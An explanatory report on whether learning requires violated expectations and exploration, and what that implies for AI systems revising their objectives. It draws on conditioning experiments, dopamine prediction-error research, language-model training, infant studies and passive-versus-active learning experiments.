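# Exploration and information-seeking as conditions for learning and for revising objectives in AI systems

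## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

In research on how animals and machines learn, exploration means choosing an action for what it may reveal and not only for its likely reward. A rat explores when it leaves a known source of food to sniff around the rest of the cage. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have studied for decades what exploration contributes to learning. Some of them now conclude from this work that today's AI systems, especially language models, lack something they would need to change their own goals.

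1. Learning happens when expectations fail. A learner whose predictions all come true has nothing to correct.
2. Exploration is how a learner finds such failures. A learner that keeps to familiar ground will seldom be wrong there, and will stay wrong about everything else.
3. A system that only interpolates, answering new cases by filling in between its training examples, therefore cannot revise its own objectives.

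The claim about failed expectations comes from the psychology of animal conditioning. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) quotes the psychologist Leon Kamin, who suggested that an animal may learn to connect a signal with what follows it, such as a shock or food, only if what follows surprises the animal. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed this idea into the best-known model of conditioning, writing that "organisms only learn when events violate their expectations". Neuroscientists then adopted the idea, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes how strongly the Rescorla-Wagner model shaped later work on learning.

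The claim about exploration comes from several fields, including the study of child development and reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests, somewhat tentatively, that children need curiosity and exploration before they can learn language.

The conclusion about objectives is part of a current debate over AI. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that present systems cannot form, evaluate and adapt objectives by themselves, and calls this the "grounded-agency gap". Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make a similar criticism about learning in general. They argue that engineers choose the data, the loss and the reward, and that the finished system cannot learn from its own experience. Richard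 Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), and denied that language models have goals at all.

The argument's conclusion depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that revising an objective is a kind of learning, so it requires whatever learning requires. The second is that the systems in question only interpolate and never explore. Both assumptions are hard to judge without first defining some terms, because the fields involved use "surprise", "learning" and especially "objective" to mean different things.

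### A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose someone switches on a household robot in a kitchen it has no record of and asks it for a cup of tea. In reinforcement learning, the robot is called the *agent* and the kitchen is its *environment*, which is everything the agent interacts with, including the kettle, the cupboards and the person waiting. The robot's cameras and touch sensors supply *observations*. These show only part of the kitchen's state, because the robot can see the cupboard doors but not what is behind them.

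The *policy* is the rule that turns the robot's situation into its next action. The *reward* is a number that arrives at each step and, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, indicates how well the agent is performing. Say the robot earns 10 points when the tea reaches the person and loses 1 for every minute that passes and 50 for a broken cup. Dupoux and colleagues write the general problem as finding the policy π that maximises

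$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on up to the last step T. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over possible outcomes under the policy, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, 10 points three steps away are worth 7.29 now. The sum separates the value of an action from its immediate reward. Opening a cupboard earns no reward and takes time, but it may still be the best action because the robot cannot serve tea until it has found a cup.

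### Prediction error, surprise and information gain

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from the literature and sorts them into four groups. Its example is a person who opens the curtains on a snow-covered street after a forecast of sunshine. The person could be surprised because the expectation was wrong, or because the forecast now deserves less trust. One group of definitions measures the mismatch between prediction and observation, and another measures the probability that the environment has changed. A third corrects for how confident the observer was, and the fourth measures how far the observer's beliefs move. Three quantities are enough for the argument about objectives.

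*Prediction error* is the difference between what a learner expected and what it observed. If a robot predicts that a kettle will boil in 180 seconds and it takes 240, the error is 60 seconds.

*Surprise* is how improbable an observation was under the learner's model, measured as the negative logarithm of its probability. If the robot's model assigned a probability of 1/8 to finding the cups in the dishwasher, and the robot finds them there, the surprise is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. An outcome to which the model assigned a probability of 1 carries 0 bits. Wen notes that surprise in this sense has nothing to do with emotion.

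The same prediction error can be much more surprising in one case than in another. If two robots both expect 180 seconds, with bell curves whose standard deviations are 10 and 60 seconds, and both are wrong by a minute, the observation is about 23 bits more surprising for the robot with the narrower curve. Researchers do not always distinguish error from surprise. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a system that learns from pixels to predict what happens next, reports that the system's "surprise" rose when objects in simulated scenes were abruptly teleported. The paper measured surprise as the discrepancy between the predicted and the observed future, which this report calls prediction error.

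*Information gain* is how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs. Suppose the robot gives even odds that the kettle works. It flips the switch and a light comes on, which happens with 90% of working kettles and 30% of broken ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, raises the probability that the kettle works from 50% to 75%. The gain is the logarithm of each new probability over the old one, averaged using the new probabilities:

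$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

The surprise of seeing the light was larger, about 0.74 bits, because its probability beforehand was 60%. Surprise can also be high when there is no information gain. Barto and colleagues give the usual example of a television showing white noise. Every frame is one of an enormous number of equally likely patterns, so its surprise is very high, but once the viewer knows that the screen shows noise, further frames teach nothing. If the robot's kitchen had such a screen, a robot built to seek surprise might keep watching it and never get to the cupboards, while one built to seek information gain would stop watching.

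The phrase *epistemic foraging* belongs with this last quantity. Ecologists model how animals forage for food, and psychologists applied those models to the search for information. The phrase comes from the literature on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception, learning and action all serve to reduce expected surprise. *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2016) used it for eye movements. Its simulated viewer had to work out which of three scenes it faced by looking at up to four locations in turn. Only the spatial relations between the pictures identified the scene, so the viewer chose where to look based on how much uncertainty each glance would resolve, and answered once it was confident. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world* (Mirza, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for the same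 behaviour in people. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to human learning generally, from the womb onwards. A robot that opens cupboards to learn what they contain, before anyone has asked for tea, would also be engaged in epistemic foraging.

### How a language model changes

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. Developers begin by training it on text prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then shifts the weights so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable. Over a text of T tokens, the quantity it reduces is

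$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and x for the tokens. This is the model's average surprise, in exactly the sense of the cups in the dishwasher. Reducing it is the same as raising the likelihood of the text, which *Against All Likelihood* (2026) calls the foundational objective of modern language model training. The product of this stage is a *base model*.

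A language model trained to predict the next token does learn from failed expectations, billions of times over. But it doesn't choose what it reads, and the text doesn't respond to anything it does. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) adds that the model predicts only one unit ahead and gets feedback on every unit, whereas children also learn from interaction, over varying stretches of time. Di Paolo and colleagues call the learning of current language models passive for much the same reason. When Patel suggested to Sutton that next-token prediction is a case of predicting and then updating on the surprise, Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

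After learning to predict text, a model is usually trained with reinforcement learning. It produces whole answers or works through whole tasks, and the results are scored by a human rater, a second model trained to imitate human raters, or a program that checks the proof or runs the code. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Unlike in text prediction, the model's own attempts determine what it gets feedback on.

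Both stages change the weights. After release the weights normally stay fixed, which is what Dupoux and colleagues mean when they write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". Yet a deployed model's behaviour does adapt to its input, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) gives a fairly pure example. It trained a network only on artificial sequences, none of them taken from a human language. With no further change to its weights, the network could then predict natural language from a passage placed in its input, and when given numerals instead, it learned to count and to add approximately.

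The remaining way to adapt is to keep notes. A *language-model agent* acts through tools or commands and sees the results, and the software around it, its *harness*, can save text at the end of a session and put it back into the input at the start of the next. If such an agent runs the kitchen robot, the file might record that the cups are in the dishwasher. The weights are the same as before, and anyone who deletes the file deletes the lesson. (Developers can later train on the saved text, in which case the weights do change, but that is a new round of training.)

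People disagree about whether language models learn partly because they count different kinds of change as learning. Sutton told Patel that if something unexpected happens to language models, "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened". Patel replied that they do adjust in context, as when a model abandons one approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. Both can be right about the same model if Sutton means a change in weights and Patel means a change in behaviour. Turning a chatbot into an agent adds a source of unexpected events, the effects of its own actions. In *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit argued that language models already fitted the active inference picture except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and gave reasons to think the loop might close. An agent that runs a command and reads the error message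 has at least part of that loop.

### Four things called an objective

The *training objective* is the loss or reward used to adjust the system's parameters. The robot's training objective gives it 10 points for tea and minus 50 for a broken cup. To revise it, the developers change these numbers and train the robot again. Nothing that happens in the new kitchen does this by itself. The robot could revise its own training objective only if it had access to the training process, which developers do not normally give it.

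The *internal goal* is what the trained system's behaviour aims at, and it can differ from the training objective. If every cup in the training kitchens were blue, training would equally reward a robot that aims to bring people tea and one that aims to bring them blue containers, and nobody watching could tell the two apart. In a kitchen with white mugs and a blue vase, the second robot would pour the tea into the vase. Revising its internal goal would mean that it stops aiming at blue containers and aims at something else. More training can bring that about, but it is much less clear whether anything the robot observes while its weights stay fixed could do so.

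The *given task* is what someone has asked for, here a cup of tea. If the person calls out "coffee, actually", the task changes and the robot follows the new request, as existing assistants do all the time. This differs from the robot dropping the request and making coffee on its own initiative. If the robot chooses camomile because it has noticed that the person drinks only herbal tea in the evening, it is still carrying out the same task, with a better estimate of what the person wants.

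A *subgoal* is a goal adopted only as a step towards another, such as finding a cup. A robot that tries the dishwasher when the cupboard turns out to be locked is doing ordinary planning.

*Objective revision* is a change in what a system aims at, rather than in its beliefs about how to achieve it. A robot making tea could stop searching the cupboard, find the dishwasher and switch to camomile, but this would revise its objective only in the weakest sense, by changing its subgoals.

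People who argue about whether AI systems have or can change objectives often have different items from this list in mind. When Sutton asked what goal a language model has, Patel said "next token prediction", which is a training objective. Sutton did not accept this as a goal because predicting tokens does not change the world, an objection that concerns what the system's behaviour aims at. He did allow that a model working on a mathematics problem can have the goal of finding a proof, but that goal is a task, which the model is "in some way given".

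Wen's main example is harder to classify. A laboratory robot is told to complete an enzyme assay efficiently, and the sample unexpectedly turns acidic. The command stays the same, and because the robot's reward favours speed, it may add concentrated base too quickly and splash corrosive liquid. Wen presents this as a failure to adapt objectives. One could equally say that whoever gave the instruction never wanted a chemical spill, and that the robot had a poor estimate of what they did want. In Wen's remedy, the agent prefers to avoid spills from the start, measures the acidity before doing anything else, and then adds the base carefully. The agent's belief about the sample changes during that episode, and then its subgoal changes.

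## Does learning require a violated expectation?

In the 1960s Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a bar for food and then taught them to fear a signal, a three-minute noise or light that ended with a half-second electric shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin counted each rat's presses during the signal (B) and in the three minutes before it (A). The ratio B/(A+B) is 0.50 when the signal has no effect, and it falls towards 0 as the rat comes to expect the shock.

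Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, gave one group of rats eight shocks, each preceded by a light and a noise together. When the light later came on alone, these rats almost stopped pressing, with a median ratio of 0.05. A second group had the same eight trials after sixteen in which the noise alone preceded the shock. Their ratio for the light was 0.45, about the same as the 0.44 of rats that had never experienced the light with a shock. The light had preceded the shock equally often in the first two groups, yet only the first learned to fear it. Psychologists call this effect *blocking*.

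The second group did notice the light, although Kamin first suspected that the noise had kept them too occupied to do so. Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 showed less fear when the light was first added, and only 17 showed more. Kamin then turned to surprise as the explanation. Because the noise already predicted the shock, the shock did not surprise the rats, and they learned nothing about the light from it. Changing the shock supported this explanation. Rats that learned about the noise with a 1-milliamp shock, and then received 4 milliamps after the light and noise together, came to fear the light (0.14). Rats that received 4 milliamps throughout feared it much less (0.36), so the strength of the shock alone could not explain the result.

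Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, found blocking again after ten combined trials. But blocking may be less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2016 Elisa Maes, Tom Beckers and colleagues reported fifteen experiments that failed to produce it, using procedures close or identical to published ones.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner turned Kamin's idea into arithmetic. In the notation of Navarro, in *RW1972*, slightly simplified, the change in the strength V of the association between cue i and an outcome is

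$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \,\Big(\lambda - \sum_k V_k\Big)$$

Here λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, α depends on the cue, and β depends on the outcome. The sum runs over every cue present on the trial, so the bracket is the error in the cues' combined prediction, which is why blocking occurs in the model.

Suppose a tone comes before food, with λ = 1 and αβ = 0.3. On the first trial the error is 1, and the tone gains 0.3 in associative strength. On the second the error is 0.7, and the tone gains 0.21. After ten trials its strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. A light is then presented together with the tone. The animal already expects 0.97 of the food, so the error is about 0.03 and the light gains only about 0.008 on its first trial. The tone and the light share the remaining error equally, so the light's strength can never exceed about 0.014.

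If an animal gets both cues from the start, each cue gains 0.3 on the first trial. The error is then 0.4, so each gains another 0.12, and both approach 0.5. The rule also covers the stronger shock. If the outcome on the combined trials can now support a strength of 2, the error jumps to 1.03 and the light gains 0.31 on the first such trial.

Other theories explain blocking through attention. In theories by Nicholas Mackintosh and by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall, experience changes how much animals attend to a cue or how readily they learn about it. A newly added light has not yet proved redundant, so the animal should still learn something about it on the first combined trial. Azorlosa and Cicala explain that blocking after a single combined trial would therefore favour Rescorla and Wagner's theory.

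Kamin's own results don't settle this. In later trials with the light alone, the blocked rats learned somewhat faster than rats that had never had the light, so the combined trials had some effect. One combined trial produced all of this advantage, and seven more added nothing. The Rescorla-Wagner rule does predict the most learning on the first combined trial, but it predicts very little even then, because with the learning rate used here, sixteen trials with the noise would have left an error of only 0.003.

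### Dopamine and the timing of reward

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores when the food arrives. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a version that works moment by moment. Let V(t) be the learner's estimate, at time t, of all the discounted reward still to come. The *temporal-difference error* is

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

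where r(t) is the reward arriving now and γ is the discount factor. If the estimates are right, the reward now plus the discounted estimate for the next moment should equal the present estimate on average. Any gap is an error that the learner can use immediately, without waiting to see how everything turns out.

Suppose a light comes on two seconds before a drop of juice with a reward of 1, and γ is 1. Before learning, every V is 0 and the juice produces an error of +1. After learning, V is 1 from the light until the juice. The juice now produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the unpredicted light raises V from 0 to 1 and produces an error of +1. If the juice does not come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

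Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this pattern with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due. This drop is the most telling observation because nothing happened at that moment except that the expected juice didn't come.

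Even then the fit was imperfect, because Schultz and colleagues noted that new stimuli also activate these neurons for the first few presentations, whether or not any reward follows. Kent Berridge has long argued that dopamine makes a reward or its cue *wanted*, which is different from teaching the animal to predict it. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine signals which events should prompt this search for a cause. They reported results from mice that they thought the temporal-difference account could not explain.

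That dispute was still unresolved in 2025. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials and measured the dopamine response to a learned cue. The response weakened when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue preceded them. This contradicted the model of Jeong and colleagues and fitted temporal-difference learning, as long as the model represented the wait between trials suitably. That condition matters because modellers have a lot of freedom in how they represent time. Schultz and colleagues had warned in 1997 that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus over such periods. If dopamine turned out not to signal prediction errors, blocking would still be evidence that animals learn from errors, but researchers would lose their best candidate for the mechanism.

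### The same error in a language model

A language model in training computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so that p_i is e raised to z_i, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Its loss is the surprise of the token that actually came next, −log p_k if that was token k. Written in terms of the scores, the loss is −z_k plus the logarithm of the sum. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

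$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. This is the predicted probability minus the target, which is a prediction error. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score of the actual token rises in proportion to how far its probability fell short of 1.

Suppose a text reads "she put the kettle on to" and the model gives "boil" a probability of 0.99. If "boil" comes next, the gradient on its logit is −0.01 and the model learns almost nothing. If the next word is "warm", which had a probability of 0.001, the gradient is −0.999 for "warm" and +0.99 for "boil". The change in the weights also depends on the rest of the network and on the optimiser, which may rescale the gradients. For very unlikely tokens, surprise can rise sharply while the error barely changes. If a token's probability falls from 0.01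 to 0.0001, its surprise doubles from 6.6 to 13.3 bits, but its gradient when it appears only moves from −0.99 to −0.9999.

Something like blocking should also occur in language models. If a model can already predict the next token from one clue in the text, its prediction error is tiny, so a second clue that always accompanies the first has little influence on the weights.

All of these rules move the prediction towards an external target, such as the food, the juice or the next token in the text, and none has a term that would change the target. A failed expectation can correct a robot's estimate of how many points it will get for serving tea, but it can't change what earns points. So even if the first step of the argument about objectives were right, it would apply only to revising predictions, and the argument would need another step to connect that to revising goals.

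### Memories that store surprises

*Titans*, a family of models from Google Research, has an extra component whose weights go on changing after training, while the model reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, took their inspiration from the finding that people remember events that violate their expectations. Their memory is a small neural network that learns to associate one part of the input with another, and it updates itself as each token arrives:

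$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

M stands for the memory's weights, x for the incoming token and ℓ for the memory's loss. The paper calls the gradient ∇ℓ the "momentary surprise", although it is closer to what this report calls a prediction error. A token that the memory already handles well produces a small gradient, so it changes the weights very little.

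The remaining term, ηS, carries surprise forward, because a memory that relied on momentary surprise alone could miss what follows a striking event. People who witness a car crash also remember the next few minutes, even if nothing in those minutes would have surprised them on another day. Behrouz and colleagues therefore let surprise fade gradually. With η at 0.5, an update of size 1 is followed by one of 0.5 and then 0.25, even if the later tokens are predictable. But those later updates go in the direction the earlier token set, so they strengthen the memory of that token and don't by themselves record what came next.

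*ATLAS* (2025), a successor to *Titans*, addresses this more directly. Its memory measures surprise over a window of tokens, so a token that is unsurprising on its own can still be stored as part of a surprising passage. *ATLAS* also uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training", because normally no skill remains once the memory is cleared.

Behrouz and colleagues reported that *Titans* did better than other recurrent models and could find facts buried in inputs of more than two million tokens. An independent test by Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), *Titans Revisited*, produced more modest results. Google had not released the code, so they rebuilt the model on a small scale. The memory helped in their experiments. In a film recommendation task, it raised the model's ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, about the same as an established system, though that system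 still did better overall.

Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from new news articles. The memory kept responding to errors as designed, but after fifty passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the changing memory and the frozen network that prepared its inputs.

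### What infants learn from impossible events

Infants look longer at events that adults would call impossible, such as a ball that seems to pass through a wall. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and found that they looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. One statistical test suggested that some small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, but another did not. Evidence from other measures of surprise is less clear. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports no difference in the pupils of 21 infants between expected and unexpected events. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* found stronger late brain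 responses to surprising images but stronger early responses to expected ones, which fits poorly with theories that the brain mainly signals errors.

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested how much infants learned, not just how long they looked, in four experiments with 110 infants aged 11 months. In the first, 40 infants watched an object behave either normally or impossibly. In one scenario, it stopped at a wall or appeared to pass through it. In another, it stayed where the experimenter had hidden it or turned up behind a different screen. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome. The experimenter then taught the infants something new about the object, for instance that it squeaked, by moving it up and down for twelve seconds while the sound played. In the test, the object and a new one moved together while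 the sound played again. An infant who had learned the connection should have looked more at the object they had been taught about.

Infants who had seen an impossible event learned the connection between the object and its sound, but those who had seen a normal event showed no sign of learning it. In a second experiment, infants saw an impossible event but heard an unfamiliar sound in the test. They did not turn towards the object, so a lasting fascination with strange objects doesn't fully explain the first result. In a third experiment, infants were taught the sound of a different object after the impossible event, and they didn't learn it.

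In the fourth experiment, 40 infants had a minute to play with the object and a new toy. After a normal event they played with both equally, but after an impossible one they preferred the object they had seen. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it. Those who had seen it float tended to drop it (p = 0.056, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance).

These results are striking, but the groups were small, with only ten infants for each version of an event. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, repeated the exploration experiment with 46 infants and found the same preference. They then turned the wall around and showed other infants a hole big enough for the object to have gone through. The preference disappeared in two further groups of 20, although the second comparison was only marginally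 significant.

Feigenson and various colleagues have also extended the learning result. *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2017) extended it to word learning in older children. *Violations of social expectations enhance infants' learning* (Cao, Smith-Flores and colleagues, 2025) extended it to infants of 16 to 19 months who saw people act out of character, for example by suddenly reversing a preference. Independent evidence mainly concerns exploration. According to Perez and Feigenson, Sim and Xu found in 2017 that 13-month-old infants reached more into a box that had produced an improbable sample of balls.

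In Rescorla and Wagner's account of Kamin's blocking, an error about an outcome changes the prediction of that same outcome. The infants, however, saw an object seem to violate solidity and then learned that it squeaked, though the squeak neither caused nor explained what they had seen. The violation seems to have led them to treat that object as worth learning about. Infants who saw a normal event didn't learn from one twelve-second lesson, but that is weak evidence that infants need a violation to learn at all.

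### Learning from what was expected

Kamin's rats and these infants learned more from unexpected events. The claim that learning requires a violated expectation is stronger. It implies that a learner gains nothing when its expectation comes true, which is false for one that follows Bayes' rule.

Suppose the kitchen robot doesn't know how reliably a cupboard door opens on the first pull. Its belief is the distribution Beta(8,2), roughly what it would believe after seeing eight successes and two failures, so it expects the door to open with a probability of 0.80. The door opens, and the belief becomes Beta(9,2), with a probability of 0.82 for the next pull. Had the door stuck, the belief would have become Beta(8,3) and the probability 0.73. The information gain from the success is 0.017 bits, while the gain from a failure would have been 0.26 bits. The robot therefore still learned from the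 expected outcome, though only about a fifteenth as much as it would have learned from the unexpected one.

The robot predicted 0.80 and observed 1, so there was still an error, and the estimate moves by one eleventh of it. But learning can also take place with no error. Suppose the robot expects the kettle to boil after 180 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10, and its measurements also have a standard deviation of 10. It measures exactly 180. The prediction error is 0 and the estimate doesn't change, but its standard deviation falls from 10 to about 7. The robot is now more confident, so a different measurement next time will move the estimate less.

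So what does learning require? For an outcome d and hypotheses h, Bayes' rule makes the new probability of each hypothesis, divided by the old one, equal to P(d|h)/P(d). The information gain is therefore

$$\sum_h P(h \mid d)\,\log_2\frac{P(d \mid h)}{P(d)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{P(d)}$$

The inequality holds because no P(d|h) can exceed 1. Its right-hand side is the surprise of the outcome, so when outcomes have definite probabilities, a Bayesian learner can never gain more information from an outcome than its surprise. In the previous section's kettle example, the gain was 0.19 bits and the surprise was 0.74 bits. An outcome has no surprise only if every hypothesis the learner still considers possible gave it probability 1, and the learner gains no information from such an outcome.

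To learn from an observation, a learner must have been uncertain about it beforehand, but its expectation doesn't have to be wrong. The claim holds only in this weaker form, which changes the second step of the argument. A learner that explores needs to look for things it is unsure about, and many of them will turn out as it expected.

Infants can apparently revise an expectation without seeing it fail. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Wu, Merrick and Gweon, 2024) tested 156 infants aged 12 to 18 months. An experimenter drew a ball from a box of red and white balls and looked at it with a surprised or an unsurprised face before showing it to the infant. After an unsurprised face, infants looked longer when the ball was an improbable colour, as in earlier studies. After a surprised face, this pattern disappeared or even reversed, which suggests that the infants had used someone else's surprise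 to change what they expected. They still couldn't have been certain which face they would see, so the weaker claim that learning requires some uncertainty about what will be observed holds.

Two other kinds of learning are better candidates for exceptions. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food, then put food at the end. Within about a day these rats made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. They must have learned the layout earlier, when there was no reward to predict and so no error about reward. This *latent learning* rules out the view that only reward errors teach. It doesn't refute the broader claim that learning requires a violated expectation, because a rat in a new maze can't be certain what is around the next corner.

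*Hebbian learning*, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connection between two neurons whenever they are active together. In its simplest form, the change in the connection is a learning rate times the two neurons' activities. Nothing in this rule represents an expectation, so a perfectly predicted pairing changes the connection as much as an unexpected one. If any lasting change counts as learning, then Hebbian learning doesn't require a violated expectation. But this simple rule would have made Kamin's blocked rats fear the light as much as the other rats did, and it lets connections grow without limit. Erkki Oja's 1982 correction stops the growth by subtracting from the input the part that the output could already reconstruct, which reintroduces something close to a prediction error.

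### Surprise without learning

Surprise limits information gain but doesn't guarantee any, as with the screen of white noise in the robot's kitchen. A language model that already gives heads a probability of 0.5 likewise learns nothing from training on more tosses of a fair coin. Each toss still carries 1 bit of surprise, however many the model has read. Each one also raises or lowers the model's score for heads, but over many tosses these changes cancel out.

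How much a learner should learn from an error also depends on how much it trusts the observation. Di Paolo and colleagues explain that in active inference, the brain gives each error a weight, called its precision, and an error with a low weight has little effect. If the kettle from the last example boils after 240 seconds, the robot's error is 60 seconds and its estimate rises by 30 seconds. With an unreliable clock whose readings have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the same error should move the estimate by only 6 seconds. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore interpret an infant's long look at an impossible event as a sign of information gain as well as improbability.

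In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a machine can be surprised. They also question the two standard measures of surprise, Shannon surprise (the definition used in this report) and Bayesian surprise (which corresponds to information gain). Their alternative is based on mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

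The problem is harder when none of the learner's hypotheses is right. Suppose a door opens on every second pull and sticks on the others. The robot from before assumes that each pull has the same fixed chance of success. Its estimate of that chance will settle at one half, and every pull will then carry about 1 bit of surprise, however long this goes on. The door is perfectly predictable, but the robot treats the results as random because it has no hypothesis in which one pull depends on the last.

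The philosopher Karl Popper thought that knowledge grows through bold guesses and attempts to refute them, a view the physicist David Deutsch has developed. Popper held that a successful prediction does not make a theory more probable, so he would have rejected the step from 0.80 to 0.82. Researchers who apply this view to AI argue that a lack of theory holds the field back more than a lack of data. They distinguish errors that a learner can correct by choosing among its existing hypotheses from errors that it can correct only by inventing a new one. A Bayesian can reply that the robot should have started with more hypotheses, including some about alternation. This works for the door because someone else already knows the answer and can add it to the list. When nobody knows the answer, the learner has to invent the hypothesis itself, and Bayes' rule describes only how to weigh hypotheses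 it already has.

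## Can a system learn enough by watching, or must it act?

A learner doesn't always have to seek out what it is unsure about, because someone else's actions may reveal it. A passenger, for example, sees the same streets as the driver. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens that were carried around learned as much as kittens that walked.

*Rediscovering Richard Held*, a review of Held's research, describes an experiment in which Held and Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled along the other, which could not walk by itself, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens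 that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so.

Weeks of being carried might simply have made the kittens timid. Hein and colleagues checked this in 1970 by comparing the two eyes of the same kitten. The kitten walked while one eye could see and was carried while the other could. It later passed the test with the first eye and failed with the second, although timidity should have affected both.

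Held found something similar in adults wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked around learned to correct for the shift. People in wheelchairs did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they controlled the wheelchair themselves, so choosing the route was not enough. Held concluded that people had to experience how the view changed with the particular movements they were relearning.

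Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results, especially those of the kitten experiment. Several found that people adapted equally well when someone else moved them, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passenger kittens had been paying less attention. They let some kittens that couldn't walk watch toy cars race on a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to see depth, while kittens with a similar amount of light but less to attend to did not. By then most researchers agreed that self-produced movement helps but isn't essential. Irving Rock had argued in 1966 that movement matters only because it lets a learner register certain information.

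Learners sometimes do better by watching than by acting. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, 30-month-old children in Germany and Malaysia recognised new words more accurately after a passive lesson than after an active one. The children in the passive group had also looked longer at the named objects, which fits Walk's suggestion about attention.

No animal in these studies was entirely passive, because even a kitten that cannot walk can turn its head. *Shared worlds, shared minds* argues more generally that some action, such as an eye movement, typically precedes every sensation. Animal experiments can therefore compare different levels of activity, but they can hardly ever test an animal that does not act at all.

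### Two networks and one stream of data

A neural network can be trained completely passively, and researchers can make sure that it processes everything it receives. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a machine version of the carousel, called *tandem* learning, in which two networks learn to play Atari video games. Each network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action available in a given situation. During training, the active network plays the game, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The passive network starts from different random weights and trains on the active network's experience, in the same batches and the same order. It plays only when the researchers measure its score.

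The passive network generally did far worse than the active one, although the active network had learned successfully from the same data. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions as best in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 games.

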